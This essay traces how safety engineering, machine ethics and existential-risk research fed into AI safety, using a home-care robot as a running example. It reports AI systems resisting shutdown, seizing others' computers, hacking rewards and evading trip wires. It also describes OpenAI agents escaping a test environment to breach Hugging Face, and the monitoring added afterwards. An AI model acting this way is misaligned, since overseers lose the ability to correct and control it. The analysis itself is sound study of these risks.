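The safety case puts the burden of proof on the company. It is also flexible because a regulator doesn't have to prescribe every measure in advance. Engineers eliminate a hazard where possible and otherwise reduce its risk. UK law generally requires them to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", so they may stop when further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. A named risk owner then accepts the remaining risk or pays for more work.

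A safety case is dangerous when people write it to confirm what they already believe. A Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all fourteen people on board. An official review found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and so they missed the hazard that destroyed it. Safety engineers call this "paper safety". The quality of a safety case depends on the hazard analysis behind it and the independence of the person who can reject it.

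### Why machine learning fits badly

Engineers check a conventional component against its specification, but developers turn to machine learning largely when they can't write a full one. No one could list, for example, every way a patient might refuse a tablet from a robot. Retraining also changes a learned component's behaviour, and so, in effect, does a change in its users. A robot trained on patients who speak clearly may misunderstand someone who has slurred speech after a stroke, even if its software hasn't changed.

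Dobbe adds that a learning system's objective combines many dangerous situations into one number, so training makes bad outcomes less probable overall without anyone naming the situations or deciding how to guard against them. Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods, which mathematically prove properties of a program, to be hard to apply to large neural networks, since engineers have long doubted that these methods are practical even for modest software. Rismani and colleagues cite an interview study with eight participants, in which Martelaro and colleagues concluded that existing hazard-analysis tools can't readily support machine learning.

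Safety engineers reply that they never expected perfect components. They think developers should assume that the model will sometimes be wrong and mostly scrutinize what happens next. The maker can't guarantee that the robot will understand every refusal, but can design it to repeat a request no more than once after each misunderstanding. Researchers at York instead gather evidence at each stage of a model's life, from collecting data to monitoring the model in use.

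These replies are fairly convincing for a robot with one job, but less so for a general-purpose model, because a safety case is about a stated use and such a model has no single use. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. Developers could still write a safety case for each product built on the model, or argue that the model can't cause a particular catastrophe in any use. AI companies have mostly attempted the second, which is much harder.

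### How the methods reached AI researchers

These fields were absent from the 2015 Puerto Rico meeting on the future of AI, and their methods reached AI researchers slowly and by several routes. York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme began in 2018 with money from the Lloyd's Register Foundation. Its online guidance included a worked example of STPA applied to a robot that shares a workspace with people. In the University of York essay on two research communities, Ward suggested that safety engineers learn about the problems of AGI and offer methods that might help. He saw a start in DeepMind's division of AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance, where assurance means monitoring and controlling a system in operation.

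Dobbe was more critical in a 2022 chapter, faulting work in the tradition of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for focusing on the inside of the AI component and neglecting the people and organisations around it. The criticism fits at least one large cluster of papers in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review, a cluster they compare with reliability engineering.

In the summer of 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who managed the social and ethical risks of machine learning, and introduced them to STPA and FMEA. They concluded that both methods could usefully structure this work, but that the pace of the industry would make them hard to adopt. The participants were recruited through contacts and referrals and already worked on such risks, so other developers may be less willing to use the methods. The study also recorded only first impressions, so it can't show whether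 the methods would prevent harm. Still, it is unusual in introducing methods used in aviation and nuclear power to people concerned with discrimination.

AI safety researchers began to adopt the safety case in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed it as a tool for companies and governments to use with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. The UK's AI Security Institute made it a research topic, and Anthropic published sketches of arguments, noting that a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages.

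Feakins and colleagues at York welcomed the interest in safety cases but objected to how they were being made. A traditional safety case begins with a system's design and continues until its retirement, whereas the new ones mostly consist of an argument that a finished model is safe to release because tests found no dangerous behaviour. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence. They also criticised a suggestion that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems, since a more powerful and opaque model seems to need a careful organisation more.

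Their own approach is hard to apply to extreme risks. Safety engineers define risk as a combination of probability and severity, and Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite. They answer that companies can apply the "reasonably practicable" test. But if the possible loss is infinite, no precaution costs grossly more than it is worth, so the test sets no limit on the precautions a company must take.

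*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) examined the earlier step of finding hazards. AI companies' safety frameworks mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasts, but described no systematic way of doing this. Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case and judged that the method could identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss. One demonstration is limited evidence, though the effort required seems manageable. In a pilot at Google that Mylius cites, two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects in a system. Finding those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major service incidents.

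Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that companies will produce high-assurance safety cases, and worries that writing them will distort people's thinking. He would rather companies collected evidence about the risks. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect such evidence, and that his complaint is really about paper safety. The Nimrod review suggests that Greenblatt's worry is reasonable even for an industry with long experience of safety cases.

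### The laboratories in 2026

OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September 2026 for training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, called safety cases an "aspirational north star". According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The guidelines covered training, the stage that Feakins and colleagues had found neglected, but not deployment. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced, and described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. This is closer to the engineers' idea of a safety case that follows a system through its life, but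 how close depends on whether each case records the hazards and design decisions, and whether reviewers can stop a model from moving to the next stage.

Incidents gave these changes some urgency. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Separately, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described how a long-running model, during internal use, failed in ways that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited use.

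Leveson's method for investigating accidents is CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). An investigator using it would map the control structure as it stood on the day, from the agents up to the managers and the board, and ask what each person believed about the agents' isolation, what feedback supported that belief, and why continuing seemed reasonable. OpenAI's changes affect several levels of such a structure, including isolation, monitoring, human responders and review by a safety committee. A CAST investigation could have led to these changes, but capable engineers could also have arrived at them without it, so we can't tell from the changes which method the investigators used.

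OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from July through its expanded monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the new system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. The replay is good evidence that the new monitoring would have caught the July incident, but weaker evidence that it would catch the next one, because the engineers already knew what they were looking for. During a training run in September, the system flagged another breach within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, though a resilience engineer would want to know how many other alerts that person had received that day.

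## Philosophers and machine ethics

A safety engineer would decide in advance what a home-care robot does when a patient refuses her medication. Researchers in machine ethics asked whether the robot itself could weigh her health against her right to refuse. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) gave a practical reason for trying in *Why Machine Ethics?*. Hundreds of engineers contribute to a modern machine, often at different companies, and they commonly can't predict how it will act in a new situation. So making engineers more aware of their own values isn't enough, and the machine needs some way of checking its options for harm.

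"Why Machine Ethics?" (2006), by Colin Allen, Wendell Wallach and Iva Smit, opens with a runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless its driver steers it towards one. Allen, Wallach and Smit asked what a computer would do in the driver's place. They also gave a more ordinary example, in which Allen drove from Texas to California without using a particular credit card, then tried to buy fuel with it and found that a computer had flagged it as suspicious. He phoned the company and explained, and an employee removed the flag. The stakes were low, but the three asked how people would feel if an automated medical system denied a relative a life-saving operation.

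### Kinds of ethical machine

James Moor, whose 1985 essay helped to found computer ethics, divided ethical agents into four classes in 2006. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, restates them with examples:

- An ethical-impact agent does good or harm, whether or not anyone intended it. Robot camel jockeys in Qatar, for example, reduced the demand for slave boys to ride the camels.
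- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine that pays out the right amount is one.
- An explicit ethical agent can pick out the ethically relevant facts of a situation and work out what to do, even when principles conflict.
- A full ethical agent can do this too, and also has consciousness, intentions and free will, as a normal adult does.

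Moor thought researchers should aim for explicit ethical agents, because full ones might never exist and implicit ones were too modest a goal. He admitted that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may be a matter of degree. A robot programmed to stop after a patient refuses twice is an implicit ethical agent, and it becomes more explicit as it takes account of why the patient refused.

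Allen, Smit and Wallach classified machines by how much their designers can foresee. A machine has operational morality if its designers can list the situations it will face and program a suitable response to each. If they can't, it needs functional morality, because it has to make moral judgements without direct instructions. Yale Scientific's example of operational morality is a care robot whose patient refuses medication. The example works for the refusal itself, which any designer would expect, but is less convincing for the patient's reasons, because nobody could list them all and the right response depends on them.

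*Moral Machines*, Wallach and Allen's 2008 book surveying the field, concentrates on functional morality. To meet this fairly modest standard, a machine must regulate its behaviour in light of the harms it may cause and the duties it may neglect, but it doesn't have to be conscious.

### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid designs

In a top-down design, programmers choose a moral theory or a set of rules and write it into the machine. The advantage is that people can inspect the rules, and the machine can output the rule that justifies its action. Some researchers wrote the rules in formal logic, hoping to prove that a robot would take only permitted actions.

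Top-down systems typically fail in situations their designers didn't foresee. Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. Moor points out that a household robot obeying it literally might have to leave home to protect strangers, or block its owner's plans because most plans carry some risk. A theory that judges actions by their results has a different problem, because every action has endless consequences and no computer could finish calculating them.

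In a bottom-up design, the machine learns from examples or feedback, somewhat as a child does. It can pick up distinctions that nobody knows how to put into words. The philosopher Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network on cases of killing and letting die, and it gave plausible answers to new cases but couldn't give reasons for its answers. Guarini concluded that principles are still needed, partly to correct mistakes in the original training.

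A bottom-up system can also learn the wrong lesson. Allen and colleagues note that moral education doesn't work reliably even on children. The maker of the home-care robot has in effect chosen a bottom-up design and is teaching the robot badly by counting every dose taken as a success. Inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers people's goals from their behaviour, is another bottom-up method.

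A hybrid design combines learning with fixed rules, for example by letting a robot learn how to talk to patients while a rule stops it from deceiving them. In the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), Allen argues that human morality is itself a hybrid. People can consider some moral questions before they act, and they return to the others afterwards, hoping to do better next time. He thought machines this sophisticated were a long way off. A hybrid's designers also have to decide whether the learned judgement or the rule prevails when the two conflict, which brings back some of the difficulty of writing rules.

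### A rule learned from four patients

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built working programs. With Chris Armen, they first tried utilitarianism, the theory that the right action produces the greatest total happiness. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a program called JEREMY, after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. For each person affected by an action, the user estimates the pleasure or displeasure, from +2 to −2, and how likely it is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). JEREMY multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds up the products.

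Suppose asking the patient again will very probably annoy her slightly (−1 × 0.8) and may greatly relieve her daughter (2 × 0.5), for a total of +0.2. If accepting the refusal has the opposite effects, its total is −0.2, and JEREMY recommends asking again. The calculation leaves out whether the patient understood what she was refusing. This is a mild case of the standard objection to utilitarianism, that it lets other people's happiness override someone's rights.

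The Andersons turned to W. D. Ross, a philosopher who held that people have several duties and that a stronger duty can override a weaker one. Ross offered only intuition as a way to tell which duty is stronger. The Andersons hoped a program could learn this from cases on which ethicists agree.

Their program, MedEthEx, deals with one dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a treatment and the health worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. Each action gets a score from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (the greatest satisfaction) for each of three duties: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. Trying again always scores −1 for autonomy. Accepting scores +2 if the decision is fully autonomous, meaning that the patient understands the situation and is free of outside pressure and of inner constraints such as pain or irrational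 fear. Otherwise, accepting scores +1.

With three levels of possible harm, three of possible benefit and two of autonomy, there are 18 cases. The team trained MedEthEx on four of them:

| Patient's refusal | Try again (harm, good, autonomy) | Accept (harm, good, autonomy) | Ethicists' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-held religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
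| Refuses relief from a virus's symptoms because of a false rumour | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
| Refuses chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, convinced that the cancer has gone | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
| Refuses simple surgery for a disfiguring growth because of depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

No set of positive weights on the duties produces these answers when the weighted scores are added up. In the antibiotic case, accepting is 4 points worse on harm, 4 points worse on good and 3 points better on autonomy, so it wins only if autonomy weighs more than 4/3 of the other two duties combined. In the chemotherapy case, trying again is 2 points better on harm, 2 points better on good and 2 points worse on autonomy, so it wins only if autonomy weighs less than the other two combined, which contradicts the first condition.

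MedEthEx instead used inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that looks for logical conditions to fit a set of examples. It subtracts the second action's scores from the first's and counts the first action as preferable if any one of these conditions holds:

- autonomy is at least +3
- harm is at least −1, good at least −3 and autonomy at least −1
- harm is at least +1 and autonomy at least −2
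- good is at least +3 and autonomy at least −2.

Under the rule, the health worker should challenge a refusal only if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or forfeit a large benefit. The rule gave the right answer in the other 14 cases too. Anderson and colleagues called the result philosophically interesting and took it as support for reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's method of going back and forth between particular cases and general principles. They said the rule also supports Ross's view that doing harm is worse than failing to do good.

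This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the right answers came from a bioethics book and the team's own ethicist, and all 18 would fit on a sheet of paper. The program shows that a machine can extract an understandable rule from moral judgements in a narrow area, which is roughly what the team claimed.

### The refused tablet in numbers

The same rule applies to the patient with the heart tablet. The scores below are invented, on the assumption that missing one dose of the right tablet would do her some harm and deprive her of some benefit.

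| Why she refuses | Ask again (harm, good, autonomy) | Accept (harm, good, autonomy) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| She understands the risk but dislikes the side effects | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +2 | Accept |
| She has mistaken the day | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Ask again |
| She has noticed that it is the wrong tablet | −1, 0, −1 | +1, 0, +2 | Accept |

The first two rows differ by a single point, which reverses the answer. That point depends on whether her decision is fully autonomous, and she hasn't given a reason for it. If the robot treats her silence as confusion and assumes the tablet is the right one, it will apply the rule correctly to the second row's scores and press her to take the wrong tablet.

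MedEthEx avoided this difficulty by asking a health worker questions and working out the scores from the answers. Researchers can now describe cases to a machine in ordinary language, though even a machine that understood language perfectly couldn't tell why a patient had refused treatment if she wouldn't say. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* evaluates large language models on cases about patient autonomy.

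The Andersons' next prototype, EthEl, reminded elderly patients to take their medication. A doctor entered how much harm missing a dose could do, how much good taking it would do, and how many hours each effect would take. The scores rose as time passed. When the learned rule favoured acting, EthEl reminded the patient, or notified an overseer if the patient ignored the reminders. Notifying an overseer is a clear improvement for the heart tablet, because a nurse could check the packet. However, EthEl treated notifying someone as equivalent to asking again, although some patients would mind a second question much less than a call to their daughter.

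### Objections and replies

Critics of machine ethics often begin by noting that moral rules conflict. MedEthEx is a partial reply because it resolved one kind of conflict, but it had only three duties and two possible actions. The Andersons expected other fields, such as law and journalism, to need their own duties and training cases.

Moral theories also disagree, and it isn't obvious who should choose between them. The Andersons relied on cases where ethicists agree and proposed leaving the others to people. Allen and colleagues question the theories themselves, asking how one that is too vague or demanding to turn into a program can guide a human being. That is a good question for philosophers, but the Andersons' answer is more useful to an engineer building a robot, though it means the machine can help least in the hardest cases.

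A deeper objection is that a machine can't be a moral agent because it has neither consciousness nor free will. Moor replies that a chess program has neither and still plays good chess. He suggests that people need free will to resist temptation, but that engineers could build a robot without the temptation. He takes machines' lack of common sense more seriously, and expects robots to manage only in limited settings. In *Artificial morality*, Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005) avoid the question of agency by aiming for machines that act as if they were moral agents.

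Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that Moor's weaker "ethical agents" aren't agents at all. The distinction affects who takes the blame, because if the robot isn't an agent, somebody else must answer for pressing the patient. Moor suggests repairing a robot that behaves badly, but that doesn't settle who owes the patient an explanation.

Moor also separated whether a machine is competent to decide from whether people should let it. A robot might choose someone's next meal very well, and she could still reasonably want to choose it herself. He thought robots might do better at distributing aid after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina, where people had done it badly.

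### From the robot's morality to its makers' duties

In January 2004 the Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio held a symposium in Sanremo on what he called "roboethics". He meant the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots, rather than a morality for robots. In his 2006 paper *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, Peter Asaro wrote that the term could cover three subjects: the moral capacities of robots, the conduct of people who build and use them, and how people treat them. He wanted to study all three together by treating robots as parts of sociotechnical systems, and he thought existing law on responsibility was a practical place to start. In 2010 a group of British researchers drew up principles for roboticists, including that humans, not robots, are responsible agents.

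In the case of the heart tablet, someone at the robot's maker has to decide whether a patient's silence counts as a fully autonomous refusal, and that decision determines how often the robot will press a patient to take the tablet. A machine ethicist would try to get the score right, while a robot ethicist would also ask who chose it, whether patients had any say and who is liable if it is wrong.

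In the essay excerpted by Public Seminar, Asaro also criticizes the use of the trolley problem, the puzzle about whether to divert a trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five, in discussions of self-driving cars, which renewed interest in it. He considers this use largely a distraction and a misunderstanding of what the thought experiment was for. He grants that it made people aware that automated systems would have to make hard ethical decisions, and that the public should discuss how.

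### Why machine-learning researchers took little notice

According to Wallach, few of the AI researchers who proposed value alignment knew at the time that machine ethics existed. Why they didn't know is less certain.

The difference in methods is well documented. In an essay in Wallach's report, the philosopher Shannon Vallor describes the field's usual tools as formal logics and decision trees rather than learning algorithms. MedEthEx did learn, but from four cases that a philosopher had scored by hand. People training large neural networks probably saw little they could use in this work, though this is an inference. Wallach and Allen had suggested that a machine might best acquire good character by learning, but the algorithms of 2008 weren't capable of it.

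Publication in philosophy journals may only partly explain why specialists in machine learning might have missed this work, because some of it appeared in AI venues. Moor's 2007 paper appeared in a newsletter of the American Philosophical Association, and *Artificial morality* in a journal of ethics. The Andersons and Allen published in *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, a magazine about AI, and the Andersons presented MedEthEx at an AI conference. Machine learning specialists may not have read either kind of publication, but that is conjecture.

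The idea that the field lacked money is also conjecture. The US National Science Foundation gave the Andersons a grant, so the field had some support, and only a comparison of grants across AI could show whether it had unusually little. A simpler explanation is that the work seemed premature. Some critics dismissed it as science fiction because existing machines were too simple to need moral restraint, and in 2007 even Moor called an explicit ethical robot "futuristic".

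## Existential-risk research and its move into machine learning

Researchers on existential risk wrote about machines more intelligent than any person, which nobody knew how to build. Their subject was more speculative than machine ethics, which critics had called science fiction even though simple robots already existed. Most of these researchers worked outside AI, and for years most AI researchers ignored them or thought them alarmist. But by 2016, people at Google and OpenAI were publishing research plans on parts of the same problem.

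### From Good to Bostrom

The idea of an "intelligence explosion" comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who broke German codes with Alan Turing in the Second World War. Good (1966, usually dated 1965) began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, meaning one that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. People would never need to invent anything else, provided that the first machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

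People who quote the passage often omit that condition, as the filmmaker James Barrat notes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Barrat also found a biographical note from 1998 in which Good, then 82, suspected that "survival" should have been "extinction". He now thought that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

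In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues start from Good's proposal of an intelligence explosion and describe the institute's aim as reducing the risk that one would cause a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Some of these researchers knew about machine ethics, though few of the AI researchers who later took up value alignment did. The MIRI paper *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* drew on moral philosophy and psychology to argue that human values are too complex to specify easily.

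The computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained why a machine with a harmless goal might still do harm. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007) described "drives" that sufficiently advanced systems would have unless their designers counteracted them. In a 2008 conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), he used the example of a robot built to play chess. The robot can't play chess if someone switches it off, so its goal gives it a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire more computers, even ones that belong to someone else, because they would help it play better. It should also protect its goal from changes, because it would win fewer games if it had a different goal.

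Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, accepted the idea but disliked the word "drive", which suggests an urge. He pointed out that people have reasons to file their tax returns whatever else they want, but don't have a drive to do it. He argued that some intermediate goals are useful for so many different final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them, and called this the instrumental convergence thesis.

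### The argument and its weak points

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wide public. Its main premises are:

1. People may build AI systems that plan and act far better than they do.
2. For most goals, such a system would do better by staying in operation, keeping its goal and gaining resources.
3. Its makers may misstate the goal, and the system would then prevent them from correcting it.

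If all three are true, people could permanently lose control of their future to a machine pursuing something they never wanted.

Many AI researchers doubted that such systems would come at all. Good assumed that each machine could find further improvements, but the difficulty of finding them may grow faster than the machines' ability to do so. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, answered people who saw no risk for centuries by pointing to the history of nuclear physics. Ernest Rutherford confidently dismissed the idea of extracting atomic energy, and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that experts can be badly wrong when they call something impossible, though they have also wrongly predicted that advances were imminent. The argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, because a system that people improved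 gradually would have the same reasons to resist them.

A common objection to the claim about control and resources is that a truly intelligent machine would behave ethically. Mark Waser, for example, argued in 2008 that intelligent behaviour tends towards ethics. Bostrom replied with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any final goal could in principle go with almost any degree of intelligence, so a brilliant machine might aim only to count grains of sand. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who plans well but doesn't care at all about pain on future Tuesdays. This is a good reply, but it only concerns which minds are possible. The blog commentary *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) stresses that Bostrom says a superintelligence *could* have stable, overwhelming final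 goals.

The argument also applies only to certain systems. Bostrom's case for self-preservation assumes an agent whose goal extends into the future, and a program that only answers the current question has no such goal. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to become consistent maximisers because inconsistent ones waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will pay to travel in circles. But a consistent machine could still rank obeying a shutdown order above everything else. How widely the premise holds therefore depends on which systems people build, and companies have commercial reasons to build agents that pursue long tasks.

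The last premise starts from a point about optimisation that Russell explains in slides published by the Future of Life Institute. If an objective omits something people value, the best policy for that objective often pushes the omitted thing to an extreme. Developers can correct such mistakes if they show up while a system is still weak, which is the usual objection, but some may appear only when a system is capable enough to exploit them. Bostrom and Omohundro had no experiments that could show how often that would happen.

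### The sceptics of 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on AI's long-term future. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, not including Bostrom, Omohundro or Yudkowsky. The panel's interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), described overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. One subgroup suggested telling the public how unlikely these outcomes were. The report gives little of the reasoning behind the scepticism, beyond remarking that AI researchers found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing.

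Panel members wanted more research on predicting and verifying what complex systems might do. A separate subgroup discussed privacy, malicious use and machines that explain their reasoning, and another discussed law and ethics. The same panel therefore considered questions that now belong to AI ethics and AI safety, but mostly in different subgroups. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traces the study of that name back to the panel.

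Bart Selman, the panel's other chair, later said that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds within five years. In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, he says the main reason was that machine perception had finally started to work. If he is right, progress in their own field persuaded these researchers more than the philosophers' arguments did.

### Russell makes it a problem for AI research

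In an essay for Edge, an online magazine, Russell wrote that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". AI researchers had built machines to maximise whatever objective someone gave them, and blamed the objective if the results were bad. Russell argued that learning what people value should be part of the machine's job, as it is for a person. He also gave practical reasons, since household robots and self-driving cars would need to share many human values.

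The existential-risk institutes saw their own concern in Russell's work. The Future of Humanity Institute said on its website that another of his pieces described the institute's position, and MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* quotes the same piece.

Russell's proposed solution has three principles, which appear in slides from the Future of Life Institute (2017). The robot's only objective is to realise human values, it is initially uncertain what those values are, and its best source of information about them is human behaviour. The robot therefore never treats any statement of the goal as final, which responds to the premise that a misstated goal can't be corrected.

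### What would the robot infer from a refusal?

In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores what happens, and the machine learns to get a high total score. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes someone's behaviour and works out which reward function would explain it. A robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning learns that its owner values coffee in the morning.

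Let θ stand for what a person cares about, and r(s, a; θ) for the reward she gets from taking action a in situation s. A number γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. In the basic formulation, the machine assumes that she chooses her actions to maximise

r(s₀, a₀; θ) + γ r(s₁, a₁; θ) + γ² r(s₂, a₂; θ) + …

and looks for a θ that would make her actual behaviour the best choice. Many values of θ usually fit, so a common version uses probabilities and allows for mistakes:

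P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) × P(θ)

The probability of each θ after seeing an action is proportional to its probability beforehand, multiplied by how probable that θ makes the action.

Suppose the home-care robot starts with an 80% probability that the patient wants her heart medicine. In its model, patients who want their medicine refuse it 10% of the time, and those who don't want it refuse 90% of the time. After one refusal, the probability that she doesn't want it is (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 69%. A second refusal the next morning raises it to about 95%.

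But perhaps the pharmacy filled the packet with the wrong tablets. She then has good reason to refuse on both mornings, and the robot becomes almost certain of something false. It makes this mistake because it explains her behaviour only by what she wants and ignores what she knows. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute were already studying how to learn the preferences of people who are ignorant or inconsistent.

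A better program would also consider that she may have mistaken the day or noticed that the tablet is the wrong one. If she would refuse 90% of the time under each explanation, her refusal doesn't distinguish them, so the robot has to ask her or check the packet.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, framed the value alignment problem as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, r(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H and a_R are their actions, but at first only the human knows θ. This gives the human a reason to act informatively, as *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) explains. In the simulated kitchen of *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the human sometimes waits because picking up an ingredient might mislead the robot about the recipe. A sick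 patient could similarly tap the label on a packet to inform a robot, but she shouldn't have to teach it to leave her alone.

Uncertainty also gives the robot a reason to accept correction. Suppose that pressing her is worth +10 if it is right and −10 if it is wrong, that leaving her alone is worth 0, and that the robot is 70% confident that pressing is right. Pressing her then has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. Letting a nurse decide is worth 7 if the nurse is always right, because the nurse stops the robot in the bad cases. If the nurse is right with probability q, letting the nurse decide is worth 10q − 3, which is more than 4 when q is above 0.7. With these payoffs, the robot should defer whenever the nurse's probability of being right exceeds the robot's confidence, so an overconfident robot would still ignore the nurse.

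The game has only one human, but the robot's maker, the agency, the nurse and the daughter may all want different things from the robot. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) drops the assumption of a single true reward and gives the human and the robot separate reward functions. This is closer to the patient's situation, because the maker rewards her robot for doses taken.

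### Five problems for machine learning

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) went further in separating the subject from superintelligence. Its six authors, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, thought that discussing extreme scenarios could lead to needless speculation. They wanted problems that researchers could experiment on straight away, and they illustrated five with an office-cleaning robot.

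| Problem | Cleaning robot | Home-care robot | Proposed experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase to save time | Wakes a sleeping patient to deliver a tablet on time | Move a block through a room of obstacles that change each time |
| Reward hacking | Shuts off its vision so that it sees no mess | Records a dose as taken without checking | Let an agent distort its own perceptions, and test whether it still does the task |
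| Scalable oversight | Can't ask about every object before throwing it out | Can't ask a nurse about every refusal | Show the agent its reward in only 10% of trials |
| Safe exploration | Tries a wet mop in an electrical socket | Tries out threats as a way to persuade | Build simulated worlds with dangers that a careful agent can predict |
| Distributional shift | Uses harsh factory cleaners in an office | Misunderstands slurred speech | Train a speech system that knows when it is unsure |

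"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" shows how hard it is to specify that a robot should avoid side effects. A designer might penalise any change to the room, but then the robot would try to stop other people from changing things too. Comparing the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing is better, but a robot carrying a heavy box can't safely do nothing. A designer could also penalise the robot's influence, measured by how precisely its actions control the future. This measure ignores the size of the effects, so a button that cuts power to a million homes counts as a single bit, because the robot can only press it or not.

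### What the translation gained and lost

Researchers could now test their ideas. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small simulated environments. One of them tests whether an agent can reach its destination without doing anything irreversible. Inverse reward design, a method that treats the programmer's reward function as incomplete, avoided side effects to some degree.

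The new agenda also made AI safety a possible career for people who trained neural networks, whether or not they believed in an intelligence explosion. Russell opened a research centre at Berkeley in 2016, and DeepMind and OpenAI built safety teams. Amodei and Olah later helped found Anthropic. Effective altruist funders and online forums supported this growth.

The 2016 paper judged a system against its designer's intentions, so if the home-care robot wore patients down as its maker intended, that would not count as an accident. Patients and nurses can give feedback in this framework but have no say in what the designer intends, and the paper leaves liability to others. Amodei and colleagues were open about this choice of scope. They listed fairness, privacy, transparency and policy as related problems, called research on them urgent, and hoped for fruitful overlap. Still, a reader could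 work on all five of the paper's problems without ever meeting a lawyer or a patient, and much of Dobbe's criticism from the standpoint of system safety concerned this gap.

Moving the argument into machine learning also weakened part of it. Experiments are most useful for faults that a system shows during testing, whereas Bostrom and Omohundro worried about systems with reasons to resist correction. Amodei and colleagues suggested "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that would reveal a cheating agent, but warned that a capable enough agent might recognise and avoid them.

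### The five problems in 2026

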